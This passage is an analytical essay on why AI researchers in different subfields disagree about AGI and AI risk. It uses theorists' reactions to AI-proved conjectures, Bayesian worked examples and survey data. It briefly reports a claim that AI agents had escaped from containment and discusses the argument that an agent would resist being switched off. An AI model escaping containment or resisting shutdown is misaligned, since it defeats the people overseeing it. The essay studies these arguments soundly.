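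Theorists don't all think this way. Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity (how much time and memory problems require), objected to the emphasis on provably good learning algorithms in *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. He pointed out that people board planes because of the safety record, not because they understand the physics. The comparison works for spam filters, but airlines built their record by learning from crashes, and nobody could learn from a disaster that left no survivors. Later that year, in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the same blog, Fortnow accepted that a crafty, hostile AI could destroy humanity but questioned the premise that people should reason about AI as if it had preferences. A philosopher or an engineer could just as easily make that objection.

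### Theorists and the AI proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to settle major open problems in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently. Researchers in this field overlap with learning theorists, and Valiant belongs to both communities. But many theoretical computer scientists never study learning, and their main conferences are FOCS and STOC rather than COLT.

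At least one warning came from within learning theory. At a mathematics meeting in January 2025, Lev Reyzin showed a slide paraphrasing fellow learning theorist Matus Telgarsky as saying that chess techniques would work on proofs and "our days are numbered".

Most of the public reactions since then have come from complexity theorists, who were surprised by the speed. In June 2026, Fortnow complained in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he couldn't get an AI to write a full proof of a trivial fact in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By November, he admitted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he hadn't imagined AI would find proofs by itself so soon, and that he had given up predicting what it would prove next. Gasarch had thought in January that the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even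 approximately, would take another 10 to 20 years. He conceded in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that it had taken seven months.

The proofs did not settle whether the systems had new ideas. In October, OpenAI's AI proved that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Gasarch had assumed that it had searched cleverly for a bigger version of the previous proof, but found that it had taken an entirely different approach (*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, 2026). A week later he still thought that current models were combining known ideas and probably couldn't produce new ones. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, described part of the conjecture's proof as "alien craziness" in messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published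 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but thought people had a lot to learn from it.

According to Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, an OpenAI model had solved ten problems by August, including one that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a student. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, reported "a complicated mix of feelings". Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, described the general mood among researchers as fascination mixed with unease.

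The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October shows that a result can matter a great deal to theorists and make no difference in practice today. The hypothesis was that solving a certain logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, helped to check the refutation, and Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

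Theorists form opinions without proof, even about their own subject. Nearly all of them believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI proved a related conjecture of Valiant's. Someone who can assign a probability to an unproved conjecture could also assign one to an AI catastrophe.

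Aaronson has also changed his mind about AI more than most. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalled that sceptical computer scientists 20 years earlier would have agreed to panic if AI agents escaped from containment and solved famous mathematical problems. He wrote that both had now happened, so nobody had to rely on "arguments and extrapolations" any more, and that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. He wants theorists to press AI companies on alignment and the pace of progress. He isn't a typical theorist, though, since he spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI. A solved conjecture is also much better evidence of what AI can do than of whether it will be safe.

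Fortnow saw the same proofs but changed his view much less. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote in December that he still didn't expect a person or a machine to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime, because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every neural network, and theorists still have "no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". A reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow was in effect predicting that centuries of human work wouldn't produce a proof.

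## Do the differences come from the systems or from the traditions?

A roboticist may doubt that AGI is near because her robots keep dropping things, or because her teachers taught her that intelligence needs a body. Researchers in every subfield work with particular systems and were trained in a particular tradition. Both probably affect their views, but they lead to different predictions about who should agree with whom, and about how views should change when several fields start using the same models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence, helps to work out those predictions.

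### Priors and evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1:4. To revise the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

**new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The tradition explanation is that researchers in different fields absorb different prior odds from their teachers and colleagues, then see much the same evidence. The systems explanation is that they start with similar prior odds but see different evidence because they work on different systems.

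Suppose the claim is that AGI will arrive by 2050. The figures are invented, and the second round of evidence has the same likelihood ratio as the first:

| Explanation | Researcher | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one round | Probability after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Sceptical teachers | 1:9 | 4 | 31% | 64% |
| Tradition | Neutral teachers | 1:1 | 4 | 80% | 94% |
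| Systems | Discouraging systems | 1:1 | 1/2 | 33% | 20% |
| Systems | Encouraging systems | 1:1 | 4 | 80% | 94% |

A survey after one round would find 31% and 80% if tradition were responsible, and 33% and 80% if the systems were, a difference too small for any realistic survey to detect. After two rounds, the doubter with sceptical teachers has risen to 64%, while the doubter with discouraging systems has fallen to 20%. Repeated surveys can therefore separate the two explanations, provided that researchers in each field keep seeing the same kinds of evidence.

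The two are harder to separate in practice, because traditions are partly based on evidence from older systems. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a New Scientist opinion piece by an AI researcher with ten years in the field, blames colleagues' lack of concern mainly on culture and history. The researcher recalls that after several cycles of hype, most people in AI had stopped asking by 2012 what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as driving. Students who picked up that habit were influenced by the record of systems they had never used. But this history affected AI as a whole, so it explains little about why vision researchers would differ from RL researchers.

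### Do people who know the same systems agree?

Researchers' views don't seem to come only from the systems they work on, because people who know the same systems can disagree widely. In 2022, language researchers in the United States and Europe could read the same papers and try many of the same models, but the two groups differed by 30 percentage points on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. That is about as wide as the 27-point gap between vision and RL researchers on the alignment argument in the interviews.

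Language researchers' views also differed by gender and sector. Michael and colleagues found that 65% of women and 42% of men thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. In academia, 85% wanted the field to draw more on other disciplines, compared with 68% in industry.

Some of these people may have known different systems. Women may have been more likely to work on topics close to linguistics, and Google's staff could use PaLM when most academics could only read about it. No existing system could settle the question about understanding, because it concerned a hypothetical model and left "understand" undefined. The regional split is good evidence that something besides the systems matters, but much weaker evidence that this something is a subfield's tradition, because the Americans and Europeans belonged to the same subfield.

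The starting assumptions may have little to do with machine learning. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend largely on three non-technical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. On the third question, it describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but is followed by another that improves even faster. If progress in language models slowed, someone who agreed with Kurzweil would look for the next technology, while someone who disagreed might conclude that the boom was over.

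Fisher and Severini rely on the writings of prominent people rather than a survey, so they can't show how common each assumption is among vision or robotics researchers. They also acknowledge that arguments about how far current methods can scale are highly technical. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and said he was worried because he was "mildly depressed". If he is right, some of the disagreement comes from neither systems nor traditions.

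### Do fields differ mainly on questions their systems bear on?

A tradition could affect a researcher's views on almost anything, but experience with a system should matter most for questions about that kind of system. The two risk arguments from the interviews allow a rough check of whether the differences follow this pattern.

RL researchers often see agents pursue the wrong objective but rarely see one resist being switched off. If their views come from the systems they work with, they should be unusually receptive to the alignment argument but not to the argument that an agent would resist shutdown. If their views come from their theory of intelligence, in which an agent does whatever brings the most reward, they should be unusually receptive to both, since an agent that has been switched off collects no more reward.

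The results fit the systems explanation slightly better, since the gap between RL and vision researchers was 27 points on the alignment argument but only five on the instrumental incentives argument.

Familiarity with AI safety doesn't explain this pattern well. RL researchers were more likely to have heard of AI alignment, but interviewees who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument. Having heard of it was more clearly linked to accepting the instrumental incentives argument, so if familiarity were responsible, RL researchers should have stood out on that argument too.

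However, the evidence is weak. The 27-point gap is 22 points larger than the five-point gap, but the standard error of that difference would also be about 22 points if different people had answered the two questions. Mostly the same people answered both, which probably makes the error smaller, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The results for roboticists are even less informative. Roboticists are used to emergency stops that work, so they might be expected to reject the instrumental incentives argument more often than RL researchers, and to differ less from them on the alignment argument. With the profile labels, roboticists rejected each argument eight percentage points more often than RL researchers did. With the interview labels, they rejected the alignment argument less often (20% against 31%) and the instrumental incentives argument more often (60% against 38%). There were only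 five to eight roboticists, so one person changing their mind would move the roboticists' percentages by 12 to 20 points.

Grace and colleagues collected data that would allow a much better test. They recorded each respondent's main area of AI and asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, including folding laundry, wiring a new house and proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. If the differences come from the systems, roboticists should give later dates than other researchers for the laundry and the wiring but similar dates for the theorems. A generally sceptical tradition would make all their dates later. Each task received about 250 forecasts, perhaps only 25 or so of them from roboticists, but an analyst could combine all the physical tasks and compare them with the others.

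### Do views move together after shared evidence?

After ChatGPT's release, researchers in every subfield had the same new system to consider. The overall HLMI forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years after the release. Nobody has published the 13-year shift by subfield, so we don't know whether vision researchers changed their forecasts as much as language researchers did.

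Even if all the fields moved together, that would not show why they originally differed. In the invented example, suppose ChatGPT arrives after the first round and has a likelihood ratio of 4 for everyone. The doubter with sceptical teachers goes from 31% to 64%, and the doubter with discouraging systems goes from 33% to 67%. They respond almost identically because Bayes' rule multiplies their current odds by the same ratio, however they arrived at those odds.

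The size of each field's shift would be more useful. Language researchers had been testing GPT-3 for over two years when ChatGPT came out, so they should have learned less from it than roboticists who had never used a language model. If the systems explain the differences between fields, the roboticists' views should have shifted more. An analyst would have to compare odds rather than percentages, because a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 31% by 33 points but a probability of 80% by only 14.

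Shared evidence didn't bring individual researchers much closer together. Grace and colleagues estimated the average forecast more precisely in 2023 than in 2022, but they attributed this to the larger sample, not to convergence in the forecasts. People who start far apart can update on evidence in the same way and still disagree. If one researcher gives AGI by 2050 a 1% chance and another gives it 90%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves them to about 4% and 97%.

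Researchers were still divided over AGI in the summer of 2024, by which time almost everyone in the field had presumably tried a chatbot. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They disagreed despite having seen much the same technology, so either ChatGPT was weak evidence about AGI or researchers interpreted it differently.

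### Do gaps shrink as fields adopt the same models?

In the early 2010s, a language researcher and a vision researcher used quite different methods. Most subfields have since adopted the transformer, which began as a system for translating text:

| Subfield | A common earlier method | An early transformer system | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | Networks that read one word at a time | The original transformer (2017) | The next word |
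| Computer vision | Networks that look for local patterns | Vision Transformer (2020) | What an image shows |
| RL | Networks that estimate future reward | Decision Transformer (2021) | The next action, given the total reward wanted |
| Robotics | Separate programs for seeing, planning and moving | RT-2 (2023) | The next movement, written as a string of numbers |

The Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats them much like the words of a sentence. Earlier vision networks had a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which the Vision Transformer mostly has to learn from data. It did worse than the older networks when its Google developers trained it on about a million images, but better when they used 300 million. Vision researchers could conclude from this result, as language researchers did from GPT-3, that enough data can replace a built-in assumption.

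*Should attention be all we need?* (2022) examines the consequences of this unification for knowledge and ethics, and cites a newsletter that called transformers "the Swiss Army Knife of deep learning". Some respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey expected the distinction between NLP and other kinds of AI to disappear.

This convergence should have different effects under the two explanations. If the two researchers with equal priors and different systems had both seen both kinds of evidence, the likelihood ratios of 1/2 and 4 would multiply to 2, and both would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 67%. The two researchers with different teachers had the same evidence from the start, so sharing it would leave them at 31% and 80%.

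A shrinking gap in percentages would not be enough to prove the systems explanation, because strong shared evidence can narrow the gap while the difference in priors remains. When the researchers with different teachers both see a second round of encouraging evidence, their estimates rise from 31% and 80% to 64% and 94%. The gap falls from 49 points to 30, but the ratio between their odds is still nine to one.

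No published survey has measured the same subfields before and after they adopted the same models. In the closest available evidence, Højer and colleagues found that research areas didn't differ significantly on whether future language-model systems will be intelligent. This is consistent with the fields' forecasts having converged, but nobody knows how far apart those forecasts were before.

Researchers who use the same kind of network also don't all have the same experience with it. A roboticist who uses a transformer still sees the robot drop mugs. A theorist, a roboticist and a vision researcher probably get more common evidence from using the same chatbot for their own programming than from working with the same kind of network.

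### Are the people closest to a technology the least certain?

In the sociology of science, *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that people who rely on a technology can be more confident in it than the insiders who build it, contrary to the simple expectation that confidence falls with distance from the technology. One of its main cases is the guidance of nuclear missiles. The people who built and tested the guidance systems knew how many assumptions went into the accuracy figures, and they were less confident than officials who relied on the missiles but didn't do the tests. The strongest doubts came from people further away, such as supporters of bombers, a rival weapon. The "trough" is the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance, where the confident officials are.

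O'Donovan and colleagues think AI fits this pattern, and conclude that "distance lends enchantment". Their survey found that researchers disagree, but this doesn't show that individual researchers are uncertain. The 51% who called AGI inevitable and the 24% who disagreed could all have been quite sure. A better test would compare the certainty of people at different distances from the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how much each person's job involved AI, and about 75% said "mostly" and 20% "somewhat", but they did not report whether the second group was more certain about AGI.

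The trough fits academic language researchers fairly well, since they tested language models closely and mostly doubted scaling. But the engineers who built GPT-3 worked even more closely with the models, and many of them were far more confident. One could argue that the engineers were too committed to their product to count as neutral insiders, but the theory can fit almost any result if people decide who is an insider after seeing the answers.

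In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Lahsen raised a similar problem with the trough after interviewing and observing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. So many groups contribute to a climate model that it is hard to separate its producers from its users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. In AI, too, a robotics company that adds movement to Google's language model uses one system and produces another, and outsiders have found many faults that a model's developers missed. Working closely with a system therefore gives a researcher more evidence about it, but doesn't reliably make her more doubtful or more accurate.

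### What counts as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, two researchers with the same prior odds can also reach different conclusions about the same system because they assign different likelihood ratios to the evidence. If both start at 50%, a researcher who gives a high benchmark score a ratio of 4 moves to 80%, while one who gives it a ratio of 1, treating it as no evidence either way, stays at 50%. Tradition would then affect both researchers' priors and how they interpret evidence.

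In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina found large differences of this kind between particle physicists at CERN and molecular biologists, although both groups call their work experimental. The physicists spent most of their time studying their own detector and its errors. Two of their experiments were approved in 1978 and ran until around 1990, but after an upgrade they collected data in only four periods of about four months each. The physicists considered a raw measurement meaningless until they had combined it with theory and simulations of the detector.

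Molecular biologists handled their material every day. When a procedure failed, they usually tried several variations and kept whichever worked, rather than investigating why it had failed. Knorr Cetina compared this strategy to natural selection.

The two groups also treated disagreement differently. In 1991 the physicists had about 45 competing descriptions of the inside of a proton. They ran their calculations with as many of these as possible and included the spread in the results in their margin of error. Molecular biologists with rival theories argued and split into camps.

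Much of deep learning resembles the biologists' approach. Researchers change a network, train it again and keep the change if the score improves, often without knowing why. Learning theorists are closer to the physicists, since they want to know the limits of a method before they trust its results. This could help explain why more of them gave very wide ranges of dates for AGI. On AGI, AI researchers have mostly behaved like the biologists and formed camps.

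Vision and language researchers probably differ much less in their standards of evidence than particle physicists and molecular biologists do. Physicists and biologists have different training, equipment and journals, whereas vision and language researchers often share a department, a programming library and a conference. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift across the field from methods with a firm mathematical basis to large experiments whose success is not fully understood scientifically. If so, a vision researcher and a language researcher who both trained in 2005 may have standards closer to each other's than to those of a student who started in 2023.

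A field can also keep its old standards in name only. *From inference to prediction* (2026) argues that this can happen when machine learning spreads through health, life and social sciences, where researchers had expected models to be interpretable. The same could happen in NLP if reviewers kept asking for linguistic analysis while every paper relied on the same few commercial models. If a survey then found that NLP researchers were strongly attached to linguistics, that would reveal little about the evidence they used.

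*Epistemic cultures* (Knorr Cetina, 1999) also suggests that systems and traditions can't be fully separated. Physicists can correct for a known fault in a detector by calculation, but a biologist whose modified virus makes the wrong protein has to build a new virus. The biologists' habits are partly a sensible response to what they study. The book attributes such differences to affinity, necessity and historical coincidence. Roboticists distrust a single good demonstration partly by necessity, because physical tasks go wrong in so many ways. Their belief that intelligence needs a body owes more to history. Both would lead them to give the same late date for AGI, so a survey with no other questions couldn't distinguish between the two.

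### Choosing a field to suit a belief

People may also choose fields that suit what they already believe. A student who thinks intelligence is the pursuit of goals may choose RL for that reason. Detecting this would require surveying the same students before they specialise and again several years later. A gap between future RL and future vision researchers in the first survey would point to self-selection, while one that appeared only after they joined their fields would point to the systems or the traditions.
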